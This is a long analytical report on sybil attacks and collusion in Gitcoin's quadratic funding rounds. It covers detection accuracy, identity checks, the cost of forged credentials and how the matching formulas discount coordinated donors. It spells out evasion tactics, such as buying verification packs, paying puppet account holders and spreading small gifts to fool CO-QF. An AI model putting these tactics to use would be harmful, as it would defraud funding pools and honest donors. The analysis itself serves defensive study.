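The number of flagged accounts can overstate the number of sybils. In GR14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts, but the reviewers' verdicts implied only about 9,900 sybils. If that estimate was right, at least 6,100 of the flagged accounts belonged to honest donors. Gitcoin had cut the number of human reviews from 12,000 in GR13 to 3,000, which saved it $10,000 to $15,000. It blamed the excess on this cut, a rise in attacks and heavier use of fixed rules, which together biased the model. The model flagged 9,358 accounts in GR14, up from 53 in GR13.

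The reviewers could be wrong too. They had no independent list of fake accounts to check their judgments against, because Gitcoin's list of known sybils came from the same process. The intervals cover sampling error but not reviewers' mistakes. Gitcoin itself called the GR11 reviews, done by eight people with little training, "fairly low quality".

*Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) gives two estimates of the share of GR12 donors who were sybils: 16.4% without "squelched" accounts, whose donations don't count towards the match, and 26.3% with them. The report was written for BlockScience, the engineering firm that had built the detection model. Up to 850 of the 1,571 accounts that people had marked as sybils were squelched. Accounts usually get squelched because somebody already suspects them, so including them in a sample makes sybils look more common than they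 are. The lower figure is therefore probably the better estimate for donors as a whole. The choice of estimate also affects how accurate the flagging appears, because the 8,100 flags are 170% of the number of sybils implied by the lower estimate but only 106% of the number implied by the higher one.

Gitcoin's governance brief used 16.4%, but the fraud team used the higher estimate in its next budget request. Gitcoin's *[Proposal] FDD Workstream Season 13 Budget Request* reports that the attack rate rose from around 6% in GR11 to 26% in GR12. It describes both figures as shares of contributions, although they were estimates of the share of donors.

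Earlier figures are even less reliable. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 10* (Bernardineli, 2021) gives an incidence of 36.2% for GR10, but this figure is based on only 94 accounts, and Gitcoin's *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* marks it as biased. For GR9, Gitcoin first reported 1,995 suspicious donors and later listed 1,486. The increase between GR11 and GR14 is too large to be sampling error, since the intervals are far apart. But the reviewers, their training and the number of accounts they examined changed every time, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the attackers.

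### How much money did the fakes move?

The fraud tax is meant to address this. Gitcoin calculates each project's match with and without the suspected sybils and takes the larger amount. The fraud tax is the amount by which the total of these larger matches exceeds the pool. In the invented round where C's backer used 100 fake accounts, the fraud tax would be about $2,580, the sum of what A and B lost.

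On this measure, the losses in three early rounds were modest. The tax was $33,014 in GR9, or about 6.6% of a $500,000 pool, and $14,395 in GR10, or 2.05% of $700,000. For GR11, Gitcoin reported $5,787, or 0.61% of the pool, although it had flagged 6.6% of contributions. The gap suggests that most suspects gave to the same projects as everyone else, as farmers might, and that few were working for one project. Other defences that reduced the weight of unverified accounts may also explain part of the gap. The measure misses sybils that nobody flagged and includes the effect of honest donors whom Gitcoin flagged by mistake.

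The $879,000 "fraud tax" published for GR14 almost certainly measures something different from the earlier figure, so the two don't show a 150-fold increase. It matches, to the nearest thousand dollars, the $879,343 donated by accounts that Gitcoin flagged in that round, out of about $3.5 million from all donors. It therefore appears to be the money that suspects gave, not the matching money that moved because of them. The comparable sum for GR12 is $621,000, out of nearly $5 million. No published figure shows how much of the GR14 pool the suspects would have redirected.

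At first the sponsors bore the cost of fake donations. After GR9, Gitcoin had no time to examine nearly 27,000 suspicious contributions, so it recommended calculating each project's match with and without them and paying the larger amount. The stewards agreed, which raised the payout from $500,000 to $533,000. This repaid projects that had lost money to fake donors without taking back what others had gained. After GR11, the stewards voted to exclude suspected donors' contributions instead, so projects lost matching funds if their genuine supporters looked suspicious.

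### The rounds of 2025

Gitcoin's results for its 2025 rounds include no estimate of sybil incidence and no fraud tax. The rounds had also changed since GR11, when the matching pool held 61 cents for every dollar that people donated. By 2025, it held several dollars for every dollar donated, according to figures from Luz.

| Round | Matching pool | Donations | Pool per donated dollar | Donors | Projects |
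|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG22, autumn 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | $5.15 | 28,190 | 496 |
| GG23, April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | $6.30 | 9,991 | 235 |
| GG24, October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | $8.18 | 1,286 | 64 |

(These are the QF parts of the rounds. The $1.2 million pool in Gitcoin's *GG23 Results & Recap* (2025) covers the whole programme, which also rewarded projects for past work.)

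GG24 consisted of two rounds. According to Giveth, the round for developers' tools took in $29,739 from 1,028 donors. The round for technical standards and data took in $6,918 from 328 donors and had a matching pool of $100,000, more than 14 times the donations. A small group of coordinated donors has more influence in rounds of this size than it had among the 44,886 donors of GR14, unless the formula or the screening discounts it.

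GG23 had two confirmed cases of projects rewarding donors. Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) announced that Pheasant Network and Vine Finance would get no matching money because they had engaged in quid pro quo. It did not say what the projects had offered or how many donations they had gained.

The same announcement drew an accusation of recycling on a larger scale than the one in Taipei. A forum user called CheatDetector claimed to have traced payments from several projects' receiving addresses. According to this user, the projects sent large sums through a transfer service to accounts that had passed Gitcoin's identity check, and those accounts donated more than 99% of the money back. Some also gave very small amounts to a couple of other projects. The user said the projects had high matching results but did not name them.

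A Gitcoin organiser asked for the evidence and said that the team was investigating this and other reports. Gitcoin then postponed the payouts. After the investigation, it changed the distribution in the applications round, one of the three, and said that it had privately contacted all the projects that had broken its terms. It then paid everyone else. Gitcoin did not say which projects had broken the terms, what they had done, or how much money it had moved. The recycling claim remains an allegation, which Gitcoin has neither confirmed nor rejected in public.

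Volunteers ran a small science round alongside GG23, with a $5,000 pool and 80 donors, and posted a report on Gitcoin's forum. They left one suspected sybil donation out of their figure for the average gift. Their totals imply that this donation was about $400, or half of all the money donated. It probably had little effect on matching payouts, because a 5% cap held 19 of the 21 projects to the same $250. One organiser also complained that projects tended to vote for themselves. The team proposed that a project caught donating to itself should forfeit the donation to the matching pool.

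For GG24, the organisers checked the data by hand and found sybils that had passed the eligibility checks. Gitcoin reported that removing them would have made no practical difference to the results, because the variant formula had already discounted their donations. The organisers did not publish the number of accounts or the size of the difference. Gitcoin has since announced GG25 as a pilot for a new funding model, but no results from a QF round in GG25 appear to be public.

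## Can identity checks and account screening keep out fake donors?

Identity checks and account screening stop careless attackers and make large attacks more expensive. They have also shut out many honest donors, and they do not stop a real person who donates on somebody else's instructions.

Organisers need identity checks and account screening because donation records alone cannot show whether two accounts belong to two people. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, by Joel_m and umarkhaneth, gives a short proof that any formula that adds matching money must sometimes reward people for splitting a donation between two accounts. Suppose a formula never did. It could then pay no more for two donors than for one person who gave the sum of their gifts, since it can't tell the two cases apart. Merging donors two at a time eventually leaves a single donor, and QF adds nothing to a single donor's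 gift, so the formula could never add any matching money.

### The Trust Bonus

Gitcoin's early defence, the Trust Bonus, changed how much of each donation counted towards the match. Every donor started at 50%. Gitcoin's *Grants Verification Score*, a guide for GR14, lists the checks that raised the figure. Linking a Twitter account and confirming a phone number by text message added 15 percentage points each. Owning an ENS name or a POAP badge added 25 each. BrightID and Proof of Humanity, which try to establish that an account belongs to a unique person, added 50 each. The maximum was 150%, and the project kept the whole donation whatever the donor's score.

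This reduced the profit from fake accounts but did not remove it. In the invented round from the earlier sections, project C's backer took $2,583 of the $5,400 pool with 100 fake accounts. If every honest donor had the full 150% and the fake accounts had passed no checks, C would still get about $1,264. Linking a phone number and a Twitter account to each fake account would raise that to about $1,773.

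The percentages were guesses, and Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022) says they "lack any formal validation". During GR14, the fraud team used six days of computing time to search 37 billion combinations of weights for the set that best separated the accounts reviewers had labelled as sybils from the others. The accuracy of the result was therefore limited by the accuracy of the reviewers' labels.

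### Reviewers, rules and a model

Gitcoin also looked for fakes among accounts that had already donated. It began building a detection system with BlockScience in GR7, and by GR9 the system included human reviewers. The system collected data on each account, and reviewers labelled a random sample as sybil or not. A random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, was trained on those labels and classified the remaining accounts. When reviewers kept seeing the same pattern, such as repeated donations to one project, analysts could turn it into a fixed rule. Flagged accounts could automatically regain their influence on the match by building a more human-looking history, unless a reviewer had marked them as sybils.

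Gitcoin had a legal reason to keep human reviewers, because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Reviewers also noticed things the model missed. One who read Chinese saw that the text on a donor's GitHub profile was gibberish. But according to the roadmap, an attacker could join the reviewers and learn how to get past them.

Gitcoin published what the reviews cost and where the flags came from:

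| Round | Reviews | Reviewers | Total cost | Cost per review | Flags from reviewers | Flags from rules | Flags from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR11 | 1,400 | 8 | $1,750 | $1.25 | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| GR12 | 6,000 | 25 | $26,350 | $4.39 | 19% | 35% | 49% |
| GR13 | 12,000 | 37 | $17,050 | $1.42 | 46% | 52% | 3% |
| GR14 | 3,000 | 10 | $3,000 | $1.00 | 4% | 38% | 58% |

(The published shares for GR12 add up to more than 100%.)

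Human review was cheap compared with the money at stake. At GR14's price, reviewing each of the 44,886 donors once would have cost about $45,000, although one reviewer's opinion of an account is weak evidence. Investigating projects gave a better return, because there were only about a thousand of them and a profitable sybil attack needs a project to receive the money. Gitcoin estimated that its GR14 investigations saved $80,000 of matching funds, more than 11 times what they cost.

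### Exclusion at the door or detection afterwards?

Gitcoin's fraud lead ended the GR14 brief with a hypothetical round of 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. Under strict verification, 20 accounts complete every check and get full weight, 20 complete some and get partial weight, and the other 60 can't take part. Even if those 60 include every fake, the round loses 40 honest donors. Under detection, all 100 accounts donate and the system flags 15, two of them by mistake, which leaves 85 accounts, seven of them fake. The fraud lead asked which system came closer to "empowering the many over the wealthy", and said in the replies that he did not know.

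One reader preferred a published entry requirement to detection, such as a set of credentials worth $25, with loans for people who couldn't afford it. The reader argued that organisers don't know that most of the 85 are genuine, because that number comes from assumptions about past behaviour and the true figure might be 35. The reader added that detection commits organisers to an endless contest in which attacking costs less than defending. Someone objected in another reply that an entry requirement would give a stronger voice to people with the time and ability to meet it.

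Gitcoin's detector did much worse than the one in the example, which wrongly excludes two of 80 honest donors, or 2.5%. In GR14, if the estimate of sybil incidence was right, Gitcoin's wrongly excluded at least 6,100 of about 35,000 honest donors, or more than one in six. That is still well below the half that the example's identity check excludes, but nobody had measured how many honest donors a real identity check would exclude.

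### Passport and the five-transaction rule

Gitcoin launched Passport during GR14 and moved the Trust Bonus into it for the next round. A Passport holds "stamps", each showing that its owner has passed one check and adding points to a total score. Gitcoin (2023) set the points by comparing the stamps of known sybils with those of known humans. On one published scale, a government identity document earns 16.0 points, a phone number and a LinkedIn account earn only 1.5 each, and the recommended threshold is 20. A "Digital Collector" stamp, for wallets that have held digital collectibles, earns 16.2, slightly more than the identity document.

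In the Beta Round of 2023, Gitcoin counted only donations from people with a score of at least 15 when it calculated the match. Some sybils passed anyway, so analysts ran more than 20 further tests on the donors' transaction histories. Many of these tests flagged too many apparently honest donors or correlated weakly with the suspected sybils, so the analysts dropped them. The tests they kept included one that flagged every wallet with fewer than five transactions.

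The contributor count for WarmOFF, a Romanian climate project, fell from 43 to 11. A team member wrote on the forum that he had personally brought in 25 to 30 people, many of whom had never used a cryptocurrency wallet. They had opened one, bought currency through one of the two or three services he recommended, and donated. This takes fewer than five transactions, and newcomers who follow the same instructions leave similar records. The similarity also mattered because another test looked for wallets with matching sequences of transactions.

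A Gitcoin organiser then examined the donations by hand and became more suspicious. WarmOFF's instructions advised people who scored below 15 to create five GitHub repositories, have somebody copy one of them, and post at least ten tweets. Only two of 46 donations used the currency DAI, compared with 40% across the climate round, and a few of the donors' wallets were directly linked. The instructions show that the team coached people to pass the check, but those people could still have been real donors. Shared instructions might also explain why so few used DAI. The links between wallets are harder to explain, though the organiser found few of them. WarmOFF kept a match of about $5,000 instead of the $35,000 it might have received, and the exchange didn't settle whether the excluded donors were genuine.

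The organiser accepted that the five-transaction rule had probably caught "some innocent new users", but said that it had exposed many more cases of collusion and likely sybils. Gitcoin published no count of either, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The WarmOFF member also objected to being judged under an unannounced rule, and asked why Passport had not required five transactions from the start. The organiser replied that announcing the rule would have helped sybils get around it and still hurt uninformed newcomers.

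For the final results, Gitcoin added a more selective test. Analysts checked whether a donor's wallet had received its first funds from the same source as another donor's, and whether it had recently transacted with other donors. Each check alone flagged a high percentage of donors. Only 5–10% failed both, and these included a much higher proportion of the known sybil rings.

Some of the best evidence came from people asking about odd results. After a participant queried three matches in the climate round, the organiser traced one project's donations and reported that the address that set up the project's wallet had also funded almost all of its voters. Earlier checks had left the project with the maximum match. Organisers have a lot of discretion at this stage. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis*, a guide for people who run rounds, tells them to download a file of donations, change a suspected sybil's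 weight from 1 to 0, and upload the file again.

### Scoring a wallet by its history

Collecting stamps was tedious, and many donors complained that they couldn't reach the required score. From GG20, Gitcoin instead used Passport's model-based detection, which only requires donors to supply an address. The model compares a wallet's past transactions with those of known humans and known sybils, then scores the wallet from 0 (likely sybil) to 100 (likely human). A wallet with too little history gets −1.

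Passport's *Available models and recommended scores* reports that at the recommended threshold of 50, the combined model passes 96% of verified humans and 3% of known sybils. A version that looks only at activity on Ethereum's main network passes 94% of the humans and 9% of the sybils. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 would-be donors were fake, the combined model would admit 768 of the 800 real people and six of the fakes.

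Those rates probably overstate the model's accuracy. The "verified humans" had already scored at least 20 on stamps, so the test left out people who found the stamps too difficult. The known sybils had already been caught, and more careful attackers may pass more often.

Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested the model on past donations from GG19. Compared with no screening, stamps alone would have moved about $9,600 of the matching money, while the model would have moved about $82,400. A larger shift is not necessarily more accurate, and the two analysts acknowledged that they had no "answer sheet" of confirmed humans and sybils. But a colleague had rated each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, and the model moved money from low-rated projects to high-rated ones. The analysts also pointed out that attackers had had many rounds to learn how to beat stamps, but no chance yet to beat the model.

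The model disadvantages newcomers most. One forum user wanted to bring in a community that had done little on Ethereum and asked whether its members would qualify for any match. A member of Gitcoin's team agreed that this was a gap and said the first aim was to serve experienced users. This would be a particular problem if a funding round for AI evaluations were meant to include nurses, teachers or speakers of minority languages, few of whom are likely to have a long record of cryptocurrency transactions.

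According to Giveth, donors could pass GG24's screening with either a model score above 50 or more than 15 points in stamps. The stamp option gave newcomers a chance to qualify, but it also let attackers choose the easier check. Manual analysis still found sybils that had passed, although the matching formula had already discounted their donations, as the previous section described.

Passport became independent of Gitcoin in 2024 and was renamed Human Passport after the identity company Holonym acquired it that December. During GG23, Human Passport (2025) described itself as both a defender of the round and a recipient. In GG24's developers' round it had 604 donors, more than any other project, and received the maximum match of $10,000. Nobody has suggested that it misused its position, but a round with money and reputations at stake would do better not to let the firm that screens its donors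 compete for funding.

### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood systems try to establish that each account belongs to a different living person, usually without revealing who that person is. They do it in several ways:

- *Vouching.* BrightID users scan codes on each other's phones to record that they have met, and get verified by connecting with someone the system already trusts. Proof of Humanity asks for a photo, a video, a voucher from an existing member and a deposit. At the time of GR14, the deposit was 0.125 ether, which applicants lost if somebody challenged them and proved that they were bots.
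- *Simultaneous tests.* Idena's members all solve picture puzzles at the same moment, so one person can't easily sit the test for many accounts.
- *Biometrics.* World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. The company's description, which appears in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, explains that the Orb photographs the eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code, and checks that the person has never verified at an Orb before.

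Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of World ID verification: a selfie, a government document, or a visit to an Orb, which scans the iris. Each site chooses the level it requires, so an organiser who announced that every donor had a World ID would also need to say which level each had passed. If the round funded tests of OpenAI's models, the organiser would also have to consider whether donors and other labs would trust an identity system that Altman co-founded.

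### What a false identity costs

The cost of forgery is the money, time and effort needed to create a fake identity that passes a check. Gitcoin's *Building Sybil Resistance using Cost of Forgery* suggests capping the match each donor can attract at roughly this cost, so that a fake account would earn no profit. In GG24, the matching pool averaged about $233 per donor. Most fake accounts could not have earned that much, because the formula discounted isolated groups, but the average is far above the price of many forged credentials.

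Phone verification is among the cheapest checks to beat. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports prices from vendors that sell text-message verifications for fake accounts. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. Globally, a verification cost 11 cents for LinkedIn and 10 cents for X. When the researchers used these services to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another.

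Passport's scale allows for this by giving a phone number and a LinkedIn account together only about three points. An attacker collecting stamps would therefore want identity documents, which have also become cheap. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security*, from January 2026, reports that a scanned document with a matching selfie sells for the price of a takeaway meal. Criminals also use software that imitates a camera to fool live video checks. If such a pack cost $15 and worked, 100 would cost $1,500, less than the $2,583 that 100 fake donors earned in the invented round.

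The evidence of a market in iris-verified accounts is weaker. In April 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that people were trading verified World accounts on a black market (Basu 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). He posted a screenshot of accounts on offer for as little as 50 cents, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. A listing does not show whether the accounts worked or what level of check they had passed. However, a World spokesperson had confirmed a similar practice in 2023, telling The Block of "a few hundred instances" in which people had received some incentive to sign up for an ID that then went to another person's app.

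AI reduces the labour needed to make an account look real. *Personhood credentials* (2024) identified the two main changes as AI becoming harder to distinguish from people online and cheaper to run at scale. The Cambridge researchers cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Current AI agents can easily do the tasks in WarmOFF's instructions, such as creating repositories and posting tweets, and could do them for hundreds of accounts. An agent could also make small, varied transactions for months to give a wallet a plausible history. AI does much less to reduce the cost of a SIM card, a deposit or a visit to an Orb, so checks that depend on scarce physical things should stay effective longer than checks of online activity.

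Nobody knows how far the total cost has fallen. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) notes that there is no shared public figure for what it costs to break any of these systems, and proposes finding one by auction. A fund would offer money to anyone who had passed a given check and was willing to cancel that identity permanently, starting low and raising the offer in steps. A sudden rush of cancellations would show that forging identities had become profitable at that price. The size of the fund would affect the result, since $10 would attract no serious attacker, while $1 million might pay for the development of a new exploit. The auction would also pick up identities bought from real people, because the fund would pay however the seller got them.

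Even an accurate price would not deter everyone. Gitcoin notes that an attacker who wants to promote an agenda may spend more on fake identities than those identities bring in. Someone who cared only about which AI evaluations got funded, not the matching money, could treat the loss as an ordinary expense.

### Real people under someone else's control

Idena is an example of a network whose identity check worked. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied it from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. (Nikulin is one of Idena's founders, and Berman holds its tokens.) Every one to three weeks, all members had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles. Bots failed the test throughout the period, and the researchers estimated that one person could manage at most two or three accounts, and rarely that many.

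Idena had also made it risky to buy an account. It locked up a fifth of each member's earnings, which the member could withdraw only by cancelling the account. A seller could therefore cancel the account straight after the sale and take the locked money.

Operators known as "puppeteers" got around this by paying members to solve the puzzles at each session, while keeping control of the secret keys to the members' accounts. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes' work, while the median wage was about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where the researchers confirmed the practice. A puppeteer could pay the local rate and keep most of the reward. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of almost half of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

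No one could tell from the network's public records which members were puppets. Many accounts sent their earnings to the same wallet at the same time, but friends who had knowingly pooled their accounts would have produced the same records. Puppets differed from such friends in who held the keys, who understood what the keys were worth, and who kept the money, and these arrangements were private.

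Someone who wanted to steer a funding round would not need the donors' keys, because a public record of each donation would show whether the donors had followed instructions. A lab employee whose manager had promised to refund a donation could pass a phone check, a document check and an iris scan, and might have years of genuine transactions. Each check would correctly confirm that the donor was one real person, but would give no evidence of who had paid that person or chosen the project.

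## Can the matching formula discount coordinated donors?

A matching formula, unlike an identity check, can compare donors with each other and pay less when their giving looks alike. Gitcoin has used two main formulas that do this. Each makes some attacks far less profitable, but an attacker who knows how the formula works can partly evade it. The more effective formula also pays less to projects that bring in new donors.

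### A limit on what each pair can earn

In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposed taking the amount that each pair of donors adds under QF (twice the square root of the product of their gifts) and multiplying it by a coefficient:

k = M / (M + T)

T measures how much the two people's giving overlaps. For every project that both have funded, the organisers multiply the two gifts and take the square root, then add up the results. M is an amount of money that the organisers choose. If M is $10 and two people each give $10 to the same project and nothing else, T is 10 and k is one half, so the pair earns $10 instead of $20.

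Across all projects, a pair earns 2MT/(M + T), which is always less than 2M. For the two rich donors from the earlier section, who each put $100,000 into project C, setting M at $10 cuts their raw subsidy from $200,000 to just under $20 and C's match in the invented round from $5,123 to about $11. A group of n coordinated donors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so it cannot earn more than n(n − 1)M. Buterin also suggested a lower M for accounts with weaker proof of identity.

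The limit does very little against 100 fake accounts that each give $1 to C. Any two of them overlap by $1, so k is 10/11 and C's raw subsidy falls from $9,900 to $9,000. Project A, with 100 honest donors, loses the same share, while B, whose ten donors gave $10 each, loses half. After scaling, C's match rises slightly, from $2,583 to $2,634. A smaller M would not help, because every pair would then earn nearly the same small amount and 100 accounts would still form 4,950 pairs.

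The formula most heavily discounts donors who often support the same projects. Two regular donors who each give $10 to the same five projects have an overlap of 50, which cuts their subsidy to a sixth. Two fake donors who each give $10 to only one project in common keep half. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen concluded that pairwise discounting does not meet their definition of collusion resistance, which requires, among other things, that a group gain less and less from each member it adds.

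*Gitcoin Grant CLR match math spec* (Bernardineli, 2021) describes the version of the formula that Gitcoin ran in GR8. Gitcoin fixed the constant in the denominator at 1, so an overlap of $1 halved a pair's subsidy. Once gifts exceed a few dollars, every pair of donors who share only one project adds almost the same amount, so the match depends mainly on the number of donors, which a sybil attacker can inflate. Gitcoin also weighted each pair by the higher of the two donors' Trust Bonuses, so an unverified account counted in full when paired with a verified one.

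In a later reply to *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Gitcoin reported that recalculating GR7 without the discount changed most matches by $100 or less. Larger changes affected about 15 of the 99 technology projects that received a match. In percentage terms, matches changed most for projects with large average gifts and hardly changed for projects whose gifts averaged less than about $50. Gitcoin did the recalculation because it wanted to show donors live estimates, and comparing every pair of donors was slow. The result fits the arithmetic above, but it can't show how much collusion the discount caught, because nobody knew which donors had colluded.

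### How CO-QF compares groups

Another approach is to treat similar donors as one. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* gives the example of four employees whose company tells them to donate to a project that benefits it. If their lists of donations are identical, the formula adds their gifts together before taking the square root, as though one person had given the money. Miller and colleagues tried sorting donors by their exact lists but dropped the idea, because colluders could each add a small gift to a different set of projects and appear unrelated. In a round with 20 projects, they could choose from more than 500,000 lists that include the project they want to fund.

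CO-QF lets each donor belong to several groups and gives a project more matching money when different groups support it. The groups could be departments in a firm or neighbourhoods in a city. Gitcoin looked for public records of events its donors had attended and organisations they had joined, but found them for only about 20% of donors. Miller and colleagues therefore used the projects as groups. Everyone who gives to a project belongs to its group, and each donor's weight in the group is the share of their total giving that goes to that project.

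To calculate a project's raw subsidy, the organisers do the following for every pair of groups:

1. Set aside anyone who belongs to both groups.
2. Take the remaining members of one group who gave to the project, multiply each gift by the donor's weight in that group, and add up the results.
3. Do the same for the other group.
4. Multiply the two totals, take the square root, and double it. (The published algorithm goes through each pair twice, which has the same effect.)

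The project's raw subsidy is the sum of the amounts from each pair of groups. If either group's total is zero, the pair adds nothing, so the project needs supporters in both groups. If each donor formed a separate group, the calculation would give the same result as QF.

Suppose four donors each give $10 to project A. Two give nothing else, one also gives $10 to B, and the fourth also gives $10 to C.

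| Donor | Gifts | Weight in A's group | Weight in B's group | Weight in C's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 to A | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | $10 to A | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | $10 to A, $10 to B | ½ | ½ | – |
| 4 | $10 to A, $10 to C | ½ | – | ½ |

Under QF, A is due (4 × √10)², or $160, of which $40 is the donations themselves, so the raw subsidy is $120. Under CO-QF, comparing A's group with B's adds nothing, because B's only donor also gave to A, and B's group is empty once the organisers set her aside. The same happens with A and C. Only the comparison of B's group with C's adds anything. Donor 3's $10 gift to A counts for $5 in B's group, and donor 4's counts for $5 in C's group, so this comparison adds 2 × √(5 × 5), or $10.

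Donors 1 and 2 add nothing to A's raw subsidy. They belong only to A's group, and so does everyone else whose gift could count towards A, so no one outside that group can agree with them. Another thousand donors like them, real or fake, would leave the raw subsidy at $10. In the earlier invented round, where every donor backed just one project, all three raw subsidies would be zero. CO-QF would stop C's 100 fake accounts from earning a subsidy, but it would also stop A's 100 honest donors from earning one.

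### Looking diverse on purpose

If donor 1 in the example gives $1 to a fourth project, D, A's raw subsidy rises from $10 to about $18.50. Her $10 gift to A now counts for 91 cents in D's group, which the formula can compare with B's and C's. An attacker can do the same on a larger scale. The table below gives the raw subsidy of a project that an attacker wants to fund, leaving out all other donors.

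| What the attacker's donors do | QF | Pairwise, M = $10 | CO-QF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two donors give $100,000 each | $200,000 | $20 | $0 |
| The same two also give $1,000 each, to two different projects | $200,000 | $20 | $1,980 |
| 100 accounts give $10 each | $99,000 | $49,500 | $0 |
| The same 100 also give $1 each, spread evenly over ten other projects | $99,000 | about $49,300 | $818 |

The organisers scale raw subsidies to fit the pool, so a project's raw subsidy matters only relative to those of other projects under the same formula. Suppose an honest project has 100 donors who each give it $10 and give another $10 to one of ten other projects. Its raw subsidy is $99,000 under QF, the same as the attacker's. Under CO-QF it is $4,500, more than five times the attacker's $818. Extra accounts also stop increasing the attacker's subsidy at some point. Ten accounts that each gave $100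 to the target and $10 to a different project would earn the same $818 as the 100 accounts. The attacker could earn more by giving more to other projects, but wouldn't get that money back.

CO-QF sets no upper limit on the two rich donors' subsidy, whereas pairwise discounting keeps it below $20 however much they give. Under CO-QF, if they double all their gifts, they double the subsidy. Miller and colleagues' first design for CO-QF guaranteed that when a whole group gave more, the match would grow only with the square root of the increase. It did this by taking an extra square root of any gift whose donor had ties to the other group. But almost all of Gitcoin's donors had such ties, so nearly every gift lost most of its weight and the projects' matches came out almost equal. Staff, round managers and grantees complained informally that they could not see how the formula was favouring good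 projects. The second design, described above, does not have this guarantee.

Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* (2024) describes a later upgrade to the formula. It uses a Markov chain, a model of movement between points with fixed probabilities at each step, to estimate how closely a donor is connected to a project through intermediate links. On that description, someone who gave only to A could still count as partly connected to B if A's other supporters gave to B. Gitcoin reported that the upgrade resisted sybils better "by a large margin" in experiments, but gave no figures. The algorithm that Miller and colleagues published in 2025 does not include this step, so it explains the principle but is not enough to reproduce the results of GG20 or later rounds.

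### How good is the evidence for CO-QF?

Miller and colleagues count 38 Gitcoin rounds since late 2023, and round managers chose CO-QF or a blend of CO-QF and QF for 32 of them (84%). Those 32 rounds gave out about $4 million of roughly $4.5 million, a share that matches the 89% adoption rate in the paper's abstract. Giveth also announced that it would adopt the formula. But adoption is weak evidence that CO-QF improves funding decisions, because Gitcoin promoted the formula and helped to manage many of the rounds.

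Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers, and all eight thought CO-QF divided the money better than QF. Five said it gave a clearer picture of which projects would benefit the community. One said it had helped with fraud, and that his team had started warning grantees not to game the system. The researchers chose managers they had not consulted during the design and asked open questions, but they were asking about their own invention, and one researcher had worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing it. The managers could judge only whether the results looked right to them, since they had no way to check.

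The paper's simulations involve 25 donors in five groups of five, who decide how much to give to a single public good. The researchers varied how much the donors cared about each other, whether they cared mainly about their own group, and how closely members of a group agreed on the value of the good. For each combination, they ran 50 trials and calculated the donations at which nobody wanted to change what they gave. CO-QF produced at least as much total benefit as QF in every combination, even when group membership was a poor guide to who cared about whom. This supports CO-QF as a remedy for the overfunding that sympathy between donors causes. The simulations don't test CO-QF against cheating, because the researchers assigned the groups, so no donor could join another group by giving it a dollar. They also had no fake accounts and no fixed pool.

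In Gitcoin's simulations of attacks, Joel_m and umarkhaneth used the donation records of a technology round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the gifts of its ten largest donors among as many as 100 new accounts each, without adding any money. Even with 1,000 new accounts, no project gained more than 0.2 percentage points of funding under CO-QF, far less than under QF. Copying a donor's whole list of gifts into many accounts makes the accounts look alike, which is the pattern CO-QF discounts most. They said they had tried many other strategies but not all of them, and that a better attacker might do more damage.

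A rare test against a known outcome gave a less impressive result. In 2023, Gitcoin's community voted on which themed rounds deserved extra support, and each round later raised money from the public. In *Q.E.D. Program Update Two*, Joel Miller recounted the votes under several formulas and measured how far each result was from the rounds' eventual shares of donations, adjusted for the size of their pools. The plain quadratic count scored 0.44, with zero being a perfect match. Pairwise discounting and an early form of CO-QF both scored 0.42, and sorting voters by their exact choices scored 0.38. Popularity with later donors is a debatable standard, and problems with Passport kept some people from voting. But the test gives no evidence that CO-QF was better than the simpler alternatives.

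By contrast, Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) reports "approximately a 50% improvement in funding allocations" over QF but does not define improvement. Its example from a real round is more useful. A project called Crypto Babes Club had 207 donors, whose wallets were created at about the same time, gave similar amounts and supported no other project. CO-QF discounts such a group heavily. According to Gitcoin, even if the donors were real, they would be "really misaligned with the larger community". That is a judgement about whose opinion should count, and someone who had brought 207 newcomers to a round could reasonably object to it.

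### Losing money for the wrong kind of support

In GG23, a project called ABI Ninja raised $79.68 from 41 donors and received a match of $5,298, about 66 times its donations. Another, SuperUI, raised $250.45 from 79 donors and received $356, or 1.4 times its donations. A participant asked on Gitcoin's forum how this could happen, and others had similar complaints. The dDevKit team had come fifth by number of donors, with 168, and sixth by money raised, but 22nd by match. An organiser replied that CO-QF favours projects whose donors come from various communities and that people who give to only one project count for less. She advised projects to encourage their supporters to fund other projects in the round.

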